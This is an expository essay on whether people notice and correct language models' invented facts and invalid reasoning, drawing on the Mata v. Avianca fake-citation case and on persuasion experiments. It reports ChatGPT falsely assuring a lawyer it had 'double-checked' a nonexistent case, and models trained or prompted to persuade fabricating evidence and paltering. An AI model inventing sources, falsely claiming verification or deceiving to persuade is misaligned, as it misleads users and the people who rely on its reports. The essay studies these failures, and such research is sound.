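# Whether people can catch and contest a language model's invented facts and invalid reasoning

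## The steps from a false claim to a correction

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent answers on almost any subject, but some of what they state is false. They cite court decisions that do not exist and draw conclusions that their premises do not support. Researchers usually call the made-up material "hallucination". How much harm these errors do depends a good deal on whether the reader notices and objects, and on how the model replies. An American lawsuit over an injured knee is a well-documented early example.

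Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck him on a flight from El Salvador to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it was filed too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, needed precedents holding that a bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing. His firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used before and took for a kind of "super search engine". The judge's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) describes what happened next, paragraph by paragraph.

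The brief of March 1, 2023 cited decisions that ChatGPT had made up, including "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", supposedly a federal appeals court ruling. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the judge that they could not find most of the cases and that the few they had found did not support the points at issue. The court searched too, could not find them all, and in April ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies. Schwartz went back to ChatGPT, which generated partial texts. His colleague Peter LoDuca, who had signed the March brief without reading any of the cases, vouched for these texts under oath. The clerk of the appeals court confirmed that "Varghese" was not one of its rulings. Neither lawyer acknowledged the fabrication until May 25. In June, Judge Castel fined the two men and their firm $5,000.

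Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was a real case, and the answer was yes. When he asked for the source, the reply contained an apology for earlier confusion, a statement that "upon double-checking" the case "does indeed exist", and the names of two legal databases that supposedly held it, according to the transcript in Mind Matters' *Lawyer Hammered for Using ChatGPT* (2023). He asked whether the other cases were fake, and the answer was no. The software developer Willison (2023), in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*, pointed out that ChatGPT had no way of double-checking anything. The model was continuing the dialogue along likely lines, and people tend to write "Yes, I double-checked" after "are you sure?".

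Schwartz gave two accounts of when he asked the chatbot about the opinions. His May affidavit strongly suggested that its assurance had misled him before the fake opinions reached the court. In his June declaration, he said he asked after the judge's May 4 order threatening sanctions, when he already suspected the truth, and that the false assurance confirmed his suspicion. Castel called these explanations "shifting and contradictory" and took them as evidence of bad faith. The transcript doesn't show whether the chatbot's denial kept Schwartz believing the opinions were real or came after he had largely stopped believing the chatbot.

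### The chain inside the conversation, and the check outside it

An error that gets corrected within a conversation passes through these steps:

1. The model states something false.
2. The user notices that it is, or may be, false.
3. The user objects, which includes asking the model to justify or recheck the claim.
4. The model concedes the error or holds to the claim.
5. The user drops the belief or keeps it.

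People can find evidence that a claim is false without recognizing it as such. Schwartz admitted at the hearing that he had searched for the full text of Varghese and "couldn't find it". He said he thought the decision might be unpublished or difficult to access. "I just never thought it could be made up," he testified. Castel rejected this account and found that Schwartz had consciously avoided confirming what he had good reason to suspect. But even if Schwartz was telling the truth, he had found the decisive evidence and misread it because he had not considered that the case might be invented.

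Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, where they define human oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when something is wrong. They note that an overseer can fail at either, by missing an inaccurate output or by seeing it and not acting effectively. A conversational model also replies to the intervention, and a confident reply may persuade the overseer to drop a correct objection.

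In Mata, though, the fabrication came to light because other people looked for the cases, not through any exchange with ChatGPT. Avianca's lawyers searched a legal database for the decisions and then, as Willison recounts from the docket, tried the docket numbers printed on the fake opinions, which led to unrelated cases. The judge also searched, and the appeals court's clerk went through its records. Unlike an objection, this kind of checking does not depend on how the model replies. It also does not require anyone to find the claim suspicious first, since careful lawyers routinely look up the other side's citations.

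The outside check can fail too. Schwartz's own search for Varghese gave the right answer, but he disregarded it. Checking also takes time and money, and Castel listed the opposing party's waste of both among the harms of fake opinions. Litigation is unusual in giving an adversary a paid interest in finding mistakes, and a person who asks a chatbot about a tax rule normally has no such adversary. Even in litigation, lawyers have gone on filing invented citations.

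### Invented facts, invalid reasoning, and who set the conclusion

The Varghese decision is an invented fact, meaning a specific claim, figure, quotation or source that a model states as real but that is false or does not exist. The reasoning built on it could still be valid. If an appeals court had really held that a bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing, the decision would have helped Mata.

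A model can also reason invalidly from true premises. Suppose it argues that airlines in bankruptcy cut routes, that a certain airline has just cut routes, and that this airline must therefore be in bankruptcy. The conclusion may be true as well, but it does not follow, because solvent airlines also cut routes. Looking up the premises is little help, since a user who confirmed both would be reassured. A user could catch the mistake without looking anything up, by thinking about whether the premises support the conclusion.

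The distinction is easy to define but harder to apply. Some of the authorities cited in the fake Varghese opinion were real, with correct names and citations, but did not support the points attached to them. One, *In re Rimstat*, concerns sanctions for lawyers' misconduct, not the bankruptcy rule in question. The claim about what *Rimstat* held is an invented fact, but a reader who checks only whether the case exists will not catch it. Inventions can also be detectable from the text alone. Castel described Varghese's legal analysis as "gibberish". The opinion begins as a suit over the death of George Varghese and turns into a complaint by one Anish Varghese about an overbooked flight. Another of the fake opinions cites itself as precedent. Castel thought that reading the opening passages of Varghese would have been enough to show that something was wrong.

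It also matters whether the model was instructed to help the user or to persuade. Nothing in an ordinary assistant's instructions favours a particular error, and admitting a mistake is consistent with helping the user. A model instructed to persuade starts from a fixed conclusion, so conceding a point may go against its instructions. Its errors are also likely to favour the assigned side, because other false claims wouldn't help it persuade.

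Mata falls between the persuader and the assistant. Schwartz's first prompt began "argue that", followed by the legal conclusion he wanted. ChatGPT gave a partly hedged answer, that the matter depended on the country where the suit was filed, and cited no cases. He then asked for supporting case law, for specific holdings, and for more cases. "The chatbot complied by making them up," as Castel put it. Schwartz had set the conclusion, as one does with a persuader, but treated the output as research, as one does with an assistant. The argument was ultimately meant to persuade the judge, who was never in the conversation, so he could not object to the model and could only check its claims from outside.

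### The chance of a correction

For a false claim to end in a concession, the user has to notice, then object, and the model then has to concede. The chance of all three is

P(correction in the conversation) = P(notice) × P(object, given notice) × P(concede, given objection).

Suppose, for illustration, that a user notices 30% of false claims and objects to half of those, and that the model concedes 60% of the time when challenged. The chance that a false claim ends in a concession is then 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.09. Out of a hundred false claims, the user would miss seventy and notice another fifteen without objecting. The model would defend six of the remaining fifteen and concede nine.

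Because the terms multiply, the result can't exceed the smallest one. If the model conceded every time a user objected to a false claim, the figure would rise only from 9% to 15%. If users instead noticed every false claim, it would rise to 30%. It is therefore useful in practice to know which term is smallest, and this may well differ between invented facts and invalid reasoning, or between an assistant and a persuader.

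The concession term is literally a probability. In May 2023 Willison asked ChatGPT for a complete summary of the Varghese case. Sometimes it produced a realistic fake, and at other times it apologized that it could find no information about the case. He was requesting a summary, not disputing a claim, but his trial illustrates that one user's exchange with a model is only one sample of the responses it could give.

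The formula leaves out objections from users who haven't noticed an error, such as a user who asks "are you sure?" after every answer. If the imaginary user objected this way to a tenth of the seventy unnoticed claims, and the model again conceded 60% of the time, there would be about four corrections on top of the nine.

The other, larger omission is that a user who notices a false claim can reject it without saying so. Of the fifteen claims that our user noticed but did not challenge, some or all may have done no harm to his beliefs. Up to thirty false claims might fail to persuade him, while the transcript shows only nine corrections. Counting only concessions would then understate how well people protect themselves. It can also overstate this, if a user reads the concession and still half-believes the claim. A chat log records only objections and replies, so a researcher has to ask users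 what they believe afterwards.

### Why detection takes two numbers

Asking people how often they meet false claims does not measure how often they notice them, because people can report only the errors they caught. In the survey reported in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants reported personal experience of hallucinations, 18% denied any, and 14% were unsure. One of the unsure participants wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected." Of those who reported experiencing hallucinations, 58% named poor content quality as the key sign, so they may miss inventions that are well made.

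To estimate the noticing term, then, an experimenter needs claims whose truth is already known. The natural statistic is the share of false claims that people doubt. On its own it is close to worthless, because a person who doubts everything scores 100%. It needs a companion, the share of true claims that people doubt. Signal detection theory, a framework for judgments made under uncertainty, supplies the names:

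- hit rate = false claims doubted ÷ all false claims
- false-alarm rate = true claims doubted ÷ all true claims

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the same framework to people who must spot inaccurate or unfair outputs.

Discrimination is how well a person's doubts separate false claims from true ones. A reader can discriminate worse than another but catch more errors, mostly because she is more suspicious of all claims. In a set of 100 claims, ten of them false, one reader might doubt 60% of the false claims and 50% of the true ones. She doubts six false claims and 45 true ones, so about 12% of her doubts are correct, compared with 10% if she picked claims at random. A second reader might doubt 30% of the false claims and 5% of the true ones. He catches half as many errors, but about 40% of his doubts are correct.

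The usual measure of discrimination is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. A d′ of zero means no discrimination; the first reader's is about 0.25 and the second's about 1.1. The criterion, a separate quantity, measures how much evidence of a problem a person needs before doubting a claim. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that a single accuracy score combines the two, so it can change because the judge has become better at telling the difference or because the judge has become more suspicious.

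Their own experiment illustrates this, although its overseers were language models, so it is not evidence about people. Five models reviewed restaurant recommendations, some containing a planted error, with the evidence of the error always in view. The models caught nearly all the errors throughout. Judged only by the share of errors it caught, the most susceptible model would have seemed an excellent reviewer, but the share of correct recommendations it rejected rose from 58% to 96% as the recommendations came with longer accounts of how carefully someone had checked them.

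The largest body of evidence of this kind on people concerns news. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled experiments from 67 articles, with 194,438 participants from 40 countries. Participants rated true news as more accurate than false news by a wide margin, 1.12 standard deviations. They were also somewhat better at rating false news as false than at rating true news as true, so they erred towards scepticism. This is moderately encouraging about people's ability to tell true claims from false ones, but I would not assume it applies to what chatbots say without further evidence.

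The participants had been told to judge accuracy, but people reading a fluent answer from a chatbot usually aren't prompted to be on guard.

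## Invented facts in persuasive conversations and whether listeners notice them

### How pressure to persuade changes what a model claims

A language model under more pressure to persuade tends to make more factual claims, and a larger share of them tend to be false. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured this by having 19 models argue for assigned positions on 707 political issues in text conversations with 76,977 UK adults. They counted 466,769 fact-checkable claims and used a model with web search to score the accuracy of each from 0 to 100. On a sample, its scores agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of claims scored above 50. The other 19% can include exaggerations and out-of-date figures as well as invented facts.

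The researchers varied the instructions on how to argue. Some prompts asked for stories or appeals to the listener's moral values. The most persuasive prompt asked for plenty of high-quality facts and evidence, and did not ask for false claims. Under that prompt, the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made more than 25 fact-checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under the other prompts, and the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The share for GPT-4.5 fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another.

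Training for persuasion had a similar effect. The researchers built a reward model to predict how far a reply would shift the listener, and used it to pick the best of a dozen or more candidate replies. On open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points on a 100-point attitude scale and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower, although OpenAI may have changed many things between the two.

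For the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, the researchers estimated 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The averages across all conditions were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. Multiplying these figures gives about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about 0.9 across all conditions. Most of the increase comes from the larger number of claims, and the rest from their lower accuracy.

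It isn't clear that the false claims made the model more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but its persuasiveness did not increase. Across all conditions, they also found no sign that inaccurate claims added to persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. They take this as some evidence that inaccuracy is a byproduct of packing in information. However, the instruction to fabricate was a weak test because it changed accuracy so little.

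Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, studied what happens when models are trained to persuade. They trained two small Qwen models with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. In each game, the model played the prosecutor in a historical trial from London's Old Bailey, with a fixed list of evidence. A larger Qwen model played the juror and gave a probability of conviction. The reward was based almost entirely on how much that probability rose. The fixed list makes invention easy to define, because any evidence with no basis in it counts as fabricated.

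With a juror who started at a 10% probability of conviction, the prosecutor model fabricated about one claim per game before training and more than six after 100 training steps. In this set-up, a juror who was harder to convince led the model to fabricate more often. By the end of training, nearly all games with the hard-to-convince juror contained a fabrication, compared with 73% of games with a neutral juror.

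The models also became worse at recognizing what they had made up. The researchers collected fabricated claims from three stages of training and asked the model at each stage whether each claim was a true fact about the case. Later versions accepted more of the same claims as true. They made more of these mistakes when asked in the middle of playing the prosecutor than when asked the question on its own. Yet any given version found the fabrications from late in training easier to spot, so training had also made the inventions cruder.

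After extra training, the models identified fabrications with near-perfect accuracy but still used misleading or coercive tactics about as often as before. Penalizing those tactics directly cut their use by more than half and reduced coercion more than distortion, though it also made the models somewhat less persuasive. These results come from small models arguing with another model, so they are evidence about what persuasion training can make a model say, not about whether a human juror would have objected.

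Models can also argue persuasively without being told to. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) found a persuasive technique in almost every model turn in simulated everyday chats, but did not measure accuracy.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

If listeners were good at catching false claims, a model arguing for something false should be at a disadvantage, since the facts favour the other side. Researchers call this edge for the true position a truth advantage. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, looked for a truth advantage in four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated its truth from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people whose ratings fell between 25 and 75, and randomly assigned the model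 to argue for or against the theory. In three of the four experiments, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

One participant thought there was a 49% chance that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence for the idea, and the participant began to write about standing up to people in power and afterwards put the chance at 99%. It dropped to 10% after a second conversation in which the false claims were rebutted.

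That participant's belief changed much more than most. The table shows the average change in belief, on the 100-point scale, for the models that generally followed their instructions. A claim counts as false if an automated fact-checker scored it below 40 out of 100, a stricter cut-off than the one in the political experiments.

| Model | False share of claims made for the theory | Change in belief after arguing for | Change in belief after arguing against |
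|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 26.5% | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 22.8% | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, true claims only | 5.9% | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.6% | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 82.1% | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first two rows, the pushes towards and away from the theory do not differ significantly in size, so there was no truth advantage on average, even though the arguments against the theories were clearly more accurate. When standard GPT-4o argued against the theories, 4.5% of its supporting claims were false, about a fifth of the share when it argued for them. The version without safeguards made 11.8% false claims when arguing against. Large changes of mind were more often towards the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared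 with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

Nearly nine in ten of the claims Gemini made for the theories were false, yet belief still rose by 16 points, which would be surprising if participants reliably noticed invented facts. But Costello and colleagues did not ask participants which claims they doubted, and someone can reject several claims and still be persuaded by the rest. The table also doesn't show that listeners penalized Gemini for making more false claims than Claude, because the models differ in many other ways.

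Differences between listeners also don't show whether people notice invented facts. People who trusted AI more shifted their views further whichever side the model took, which suggests a general readiness to believe it rather than an ability to tell true claims from false ones. Frequent users of AI shifted less, but that estimate combines shifts in both directions, so they may have resisted accurate arguments as much as false ones.

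### How listeners rated a model that misled them

In the first two experiments, participants rated the model that argued for the theory more favourably than the one that argued against it. With the unguarded GPT-4o, the model arguing for the theory scored 6.2 out of 10 for telling them new information and 4.1 out of 5 for the strength of its arguments, compared with 5.1 and 3.8 for the model arguing against it. Participants also found the model arguing for the theory less adversarial. They rated the two about equally biased, even though the instructions for the model arguing for the theory allowed it to invent evidence, and more than twice the share of its claims were false. Participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, so they may have found a model that agreed with the theory more pleasant to talk to.

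The paper's pooled analysis reports the reverse, with the model arguing against the theory rated 0.23 standard deviations higher overall. This analysis covers all four experiments but counts only conversations in which the model followed its instructions. The abstract and discussion still report the earlier finding. The later experiments may have reversed the average, or the sentence reporting the pooled result may have swapped the two conditions. The main text doesn't give separate ratings for the later experiments, so readers can't tell which explanation is right. It is therefore safer to say that GPT-4o still received good ratings when it misled people in the first two experiments than that listeners generally prefer a misleading model. The pooled analysis also found no reliable sign that the gap in ratings depended on how false the claims were.

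Participants were more guarded about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, they wrote imaginary social media posts before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share them. The case against the theory lowered the share of people who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points. The case for it, whether from Claude or Grok, raised that share by about 9 points each, but neither rise was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that people may be more careful about sharing claims that could be false. If so, some listeners had doubts that their belief ratings did not show.

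### Telling the model to use only true claims

In the third experiment, the researchers removed the permission to invent evidence and told standard GPT-4o that it must always use accurate and truthful arguments. When it argued for the theories, the share of its claims that were false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and its effect on belief fell by roughly two-thirds. Its effect when arguing against the theories stayed about the same.

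Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the model was assigned to support the theory but did not. These made up about 15% of the conversations with that assignment, and in them the model often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14 points in these conversations. In the rest, the model argued for the theory and kept 64% of the effect that standard GPT-4o had achieved when it was allowed to lie.

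The likely explanation is paltering, or misleading someone with statements that are each true. Suppose a model tells a listener that a warehouse burned down, that its owner had raised the insurance a month earlier, and that the owner had met a local official that week. All of this may be true, but if the model leaves out that the insurance goes up every January and that the official meets every business owner in town, the listener may conclude that there was a plot. Costello and colleagues found that accurate conversations could be nearly as effective as the rest. Belief rose by 11.5 points in the most accurate quarter of standard GPT-4o's conversations in favour of a theory, compared with 11.9 points overall.

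Listeners who notice false claims can still be misled by paltering, the use of true statements to deceive. Looking up each statement would only reassure them, as it would with invalid reasoning from true premises. They have to think about what is missing and whether the facts support the conclusion.

In the fourth experiment, participants' final beliefs depended heavily on which company's model they got. When instructed to promote the theory, GPT-5.2 tried to do so in only 21% of conversations, while the other three models complied 88% to 97% of the time. GPT-5.2 had the same permission to invent evidence, but in most of its other conversations it argued against the theory. Only 3.6% of its claims in this condition were false, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points.

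### Why the correction worked

Everyone who had heard the case for a theory then received a correction. They first read a notice that the model might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood it. They then talked with a fresh copy of GPT-4o that had the full transcript and instructions to rebut each false claim. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points during this stage and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second, it fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below the start. In the fourth experiment, both groups received a correction, which reversed the effect of arguing for the theories but preserved the effect of arguing against them.

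This is encouraging evidence that people are willing to change their minds once somebody points out an error, but it provides little evidence about whether they can find one themselves. The participants did not have to notice anything, because another model had searched the transcript for them and a written notice had warned them that they had probably read false claims. The correction also followed immediately, before the belief had time to settle. And since participants moved towards whichever model came last, the result doesn't show that they could have chosen between the two models unaided.

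### What a correlation of 0.05 can show

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked listeners whether they thought their partner had made things up. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, and compared AI models with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers. The AI models were more persuasive than every group of humans and made many more claims, about 37 fact-checkable ones per conversation. An AI reply averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the models to human reply length and speed, the count fell to about 12 claims and the models did no better than coached debaters.

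The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with the listener's sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up". The correlation was 0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1 where zero means no linear relationship. Squaring it shows that the two measures shared only a quarter of one percent of their variation, so listeners' reported suspicion of lying was nearly useless for judging how inaccurate a conversation was.

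The correlation is weaker evidence about whether people notice individual false claims, because it compares whole conversations. Someone who spots a wrong figure may think it was an honest mistake and say the partner did not lie. Another listener may catch the only false claim in a conversation and decide the partner is a liar. People who wrongly suspect true claims also weaken the correlation. It cannot distinguish any of these listeners from one who noticed nothing.

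The correlation also depends on how much the conversations differ in how many of their claims are false. Suppose that every conversation contains the same number of claims, that half the conversations have three false ones and half have four, and that listeners report lying exactly when they have caught at least one. If they have a 10% chance of catching each false claim, the correlation is about 0.08. Raising that chance fivefold, to 50%, raises the correlation only to about 0.11, because most listeners in both groups then catch at least one false claim.

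Accuracy varied widely between the models in the experiments, so a narrow spread probably doesn't explain why the reported correlation was only 0.05. If half the conversations contained two false claims and the rest contained four, listeners who caught just 10% of them would still produce a correlation of about 0.17. Measurement error would lower that figure, but the error would have to be large. If the fact-checking had a reliability of 0.7 and the listeners' rating 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.05 would correspond to a true correlation of only about 0.08. So either listeners noticed very little or they seldom treated what they noticed as a sign of lying.

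The same experiments contain evidence that doesn't rely on accusations of lying. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated as accurate ones with how much listeners' attitudes changed, and as strongly associated with the feeling of having learned a lot. Listeners who silently rejected false claims should have been less persuaded by them and felt they had learned less from them. These are again patterns across conversations, so some people may have rejected some claims, but the patterns make it unlikely that listeners silently rejected most of the false ones.

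### Catching one false claim and catching all of them

A listener is much more likely to catch at least one of several false claims than to catch all of them. Suppose a conversation contains three false claims and the listener has a 10% chance of catching each, independently of the others. The chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The chance of catching all three is 0.1³, or 0.1%. On average, the listener misses 2.7 of the three.

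With seven false claims, close to the estimate for the most persuasive set-ups in the political experiments, the same listener would catch at least one 52% of the time but would still miss an average of 6.3. Adding false claims makes it more likely that the listener catches one, but it also leaves them with more false beliefs if they reject only that claim and don't start to doubt everything else the model has stated. If this wider doubt were common and strong, conversations with many false claims should have been noticeably less persuasive for their length, and the 2026 experiments give no sign of that.

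Treating the catches as independent is a simplification, because claims in a conversation usually concern one subject, and a listener who knows enough to catch one false claim is more likely to catch the others. In the extreme case, 10% of listeners would know the subject well and catch all three false claims, while the rest would catch none. Each claim would still have a 10% chance of being caught, but only 10% of listeners would catch anything. Real audiences presumably fall somewhere between this case and full independence.

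### Asking readers to find the errors

The 10% is only an illustration, but Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, measured an actual rate among 419 American adults. For each of 54 general-knowledge questions, they had GPT-3.5 write a correct answer, an answer with a subtle fabrication, and an answer with an obvious fabrication. In their example, the correct answer gives a colour as white, the subtle fabrication gives it as pale violet, and the obvious one gives it as neon green and adds a secret kept by space agencies.

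Participants each rated the accuracy of 18 answers on a five-point scale. Without a warning, they rated 25% of the subtle fabrications and 48% of the obvious ones as inaccurate. Their average ratings were 4.0 for correct answers, 3.3 for subtle fabrications and 2.6 for obvious ones. So they could partly tell true answers from false ones, but they missed most of the subtle fabrications even though their task was to judge accuracy.

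Nahar and colleagues describe this performance as near or below chance. They set chance at 40% because two of the five points on the scale counted as detecting a fabrication, but that benchmark assumes people pick points at random. Participants tended to believe what they read, and "unsure" answers counted as failures to detect. Scores below 40% on the subtle fabrications therefore mostly reflect reluctance to call something inaccurate rather than an inability to tell fabrications from accurate statements.

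At the 25% rate, a reader facing three subtle fabrications, as in the earlier example, would catch at least one 58% of the time and all three 1.6% of the time. These figures are probably too high for a conversation, where nobody asks the listener to rate each claim. However, GPT-3.5 is an old model, and it wrote these fabrications on request. Current models may make fewer errors on such questions, and the remaining ones may be easier or harder to spot.

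A stricter test is to have readers mark the false passage. Marking the right sentence clearly shows that a reader noticed the claim, whereas a low rating for the whole answer may reflect dislike of something else in it. The health study *MedHalu* (2024) asked 30 medical experts and 30 laypeople to decide whether an answer contained an invention and then highlight it. Highlighting in the persuasion experiments would show directly whether people notice individual claims, which the correlation across conversations cannot show.

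A brain-recording experiment found no sign that people notice a language model's errors without reporting them. In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026), researchers recorded electrical activity in the brains of 27 people as they read text from a language model. Brain responses to invented content differed from responses to the rest of the text only when the reader correctly recognized the invention. An experiment this small could have missed a weak response, and the result may depend on what the readers already knew. Still, it suggests that many errors go unchallenged because readers never notice them, rather than because they are too polite or tired to object.

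In Nahar's study, 71% of participants later said they had judged answers to be fabricated because the claims were unverifiable, and 58% mentioned logical errors. Knowing the material in advance is a better defence than relying on such clues. One participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* used models only to shorten or rearrange text they had already written, and could discard a result that seemed wrong. A listener hearing new information from a persuasive model has no original text to compare it with.

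### What a warning changes

Half of the participants in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues saw a warning next to every answer that the responses might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts. They caught 32% of the subtle fabrications and 57% of the obvious ones, compared with 25% and 48% among participants who saw no warning. Their ratings of the correct answers did not differ significantly, averaging 4.00 with the warning and 3.98 without it. The warning therefore seems to have made people slightly better at telling fabricated answers from correct ones, without making them suspicious of everything. That is the usual worry about general warnings, and some earlier research on news had found such an effect.

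Even with the warning, people missed two-thirds of the subtle fabrications. For someone who encountered three of them, the warning would raise the chance of catching at least one from 58% to 69%, and the chance of catching all three from about 1.6% to 3.3%. The warning made people dislike the fabricated answers more, but it did not significantly reduce how often they clicked to like or share them.

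A warning shown once, at the start, may do less than one beside each answer. The consent statement in the conspiracy experiments included a warning that the information might not be accurate, but the models still changed participants' beliefs. Every group saw the warning, so the experiments can't show how much it helped.

### Whether paid participants had reason to check

One objection is that these studies made invented facts hard to catch. Participants took part for money, their pay did not depend on being right, and they had little time to look things up. In the fourth conspiracy experiment, the model produced about 2,580 words in a typical conversation of just under ten minutes, or roughly 270 words a minute, and the participant also had to write replies. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, the platform ended a conversation if either side was inactive for four minutes. Listeners in those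 experiments also did not know whether their partner was a human or an AI, so they had no particular reason to expect the kind of facts that language models invent.

The reply is persuasive about outside checking. In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), readers who received web search results alongside a model's answers were better at detecting hallucinations. The low detection rates in other studies therefore partly reflect the information participants were given. The researchers point out that their participants had no personal motive to find an accurate answer, and that people who look for information voluntarily may value the chance to verify it more. Someone about to take a medicine or sign a contract has a much better reason to check than a survey participant discussing a policy.

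Lack of motivation doesn't fully explain why people miss invented facts, though. Nahar's participants were asked only to judge whether the answers were accurate, and they still missed most of the subtle fabrications. The people in the conspiracy experiments had chosen the topic themselves and had written down why they half believed it. Checking also takes effort. The readers who received search results rated the model lower after learning of its errors, and the researchers think having to read so much extra material may have contributed.

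Following up with listeners months later does not settle how much they check claims either. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted listeners from their first three experiments again after five to ten months, which was enough time for anyone who wanted to look up a claim to do so. The effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 for the AI conversations, and from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero, for the human persuaders. Some listeners may have discovered that what they had heard was false, but since both effects faded, ordinary forgetting could explain the decline just as well.

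## Whether people notice invalid reasoning

A reader can spot invalid reasoning without outside sources, as in the example of the airline that cut its routes. But they have to examine the argument's steps to do so, and they have little reason to do that when the argument is fluent.

### Finding the fault when every premise is true

Suppose a model's output contains this argument that speed cameras work. A town put cameras at the ten junctions that had the most crashes last year. Crashes there fell from 78 last year to 40 this year. Traffic was the same in both years, and nobody altered the roads. The cameras therefore prevented 38 crashes.

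Even if everything before the last sentence is true, the argument has a fault. To find it, a reader has to separate the conclusion, that the cameras prevented crashes, from the observation that crashes fell. She then has to identify the unstated assumption that connects the two, which is that the ten junctions would have had about 78 crashes again without the cameras. Finally, she has to ask whether that assumption could be false while every stated premise is true.

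Crashes at the chosen junctions could have fallen without the cameras. Suppose the town has 100 equally dangerous junctions, each averaging four crashes a year. Some will have a bad year by chance. If the crashes are independent, the ten worst junctions will have a total of about 78 crashes that year and, on average, about 40 the next, with or without cameras. The town chose its junctions because they had just had a bad year, a detail given at the start of the model's answer.

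Readers can see the gap in this argument only if they know that more ordinary results tend to follow extreme ones, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Someone who has never met the idea could reread the argument many times without seeing the gap.

A reader also needs to judge which gaps in an argument matter. An argument is strictly valid only if its premises guarantee its conclusion. Most good everyday arguments don't meet that standard, so a reader who rejected every argument that fell short of it would reject many good ones.

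### Explanations for false headlines

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested whether invalid explanations are less persuasive than valid ones. They had 589 American adults each rate 20 news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, an AI system labelled the headline true or false, and the participant could revise the rating. About half of the participants saw only the label, and the rest also saw an explanation by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Around half of the labels were wrong.

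The researchers broke each explanation into premises and a conclusion, and classed it as valid if its truth would guarantee that the label was right. In one example from the study's 2024 preprint, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, a false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of abortions, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". GPT-3 supported the headline by stating that the organization would launch a bus tour to publicize a campaign. A reader can reject this explanation without checking whether the tour exists, because a bus tour isn't the event in the headline.

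Wrong labels were persuasive even without an explanation. Participants rated false headlines 0.71 points higher after a wrong label than after a correct one, and explanations widened the gap to 1.03 points. For true headlines, a wrong label lowered belief by about 1.0 point without an explanation and 1.4 points with one.

Invalid explanations swayed belief in false headlines less than valid ones did, but they apparently still had some effect. In Danry and colleagues' regression, a wrong label raised belief in false headlines by 0.92 points when its explanation was valid and by 0.57 points, about three-fifths as much, when it was invalid. They write in their discussion that invalid explanations had no effect on belief in false headlines, but their regression doesn't support that. They found no significant difference between valid and invalid explanations for true headlines, or in a parallel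 experiment in which 610 people rated trivia statements.

Even the 0.57 is doubtful. Danry and colleagues say the analysis covers only ratings made after an explanation, but their table lists all 11,780 ratings, including those from people who saw only labels. The estimates don't fit that description either. Among people who saw explanations, the overall effect on false headlines was 1.03 points, which is too high to be an average of 0.92 and 0.57. If the analysis did include people who never saw the explanations, we can't tell from these figures how much validity mattered to those who did.

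The comparison also rests on few examples. The experiment used 28 headlines, each with one deceptive explanation, so the valid and invalid explanations belonged to different headlines. Perhaps seven of the false headlines had an invalid explanation, and some of those headlines may have been less believable for other reasons. A better test would pair each headline with a valid explanation for some readers and an invalid one for others.

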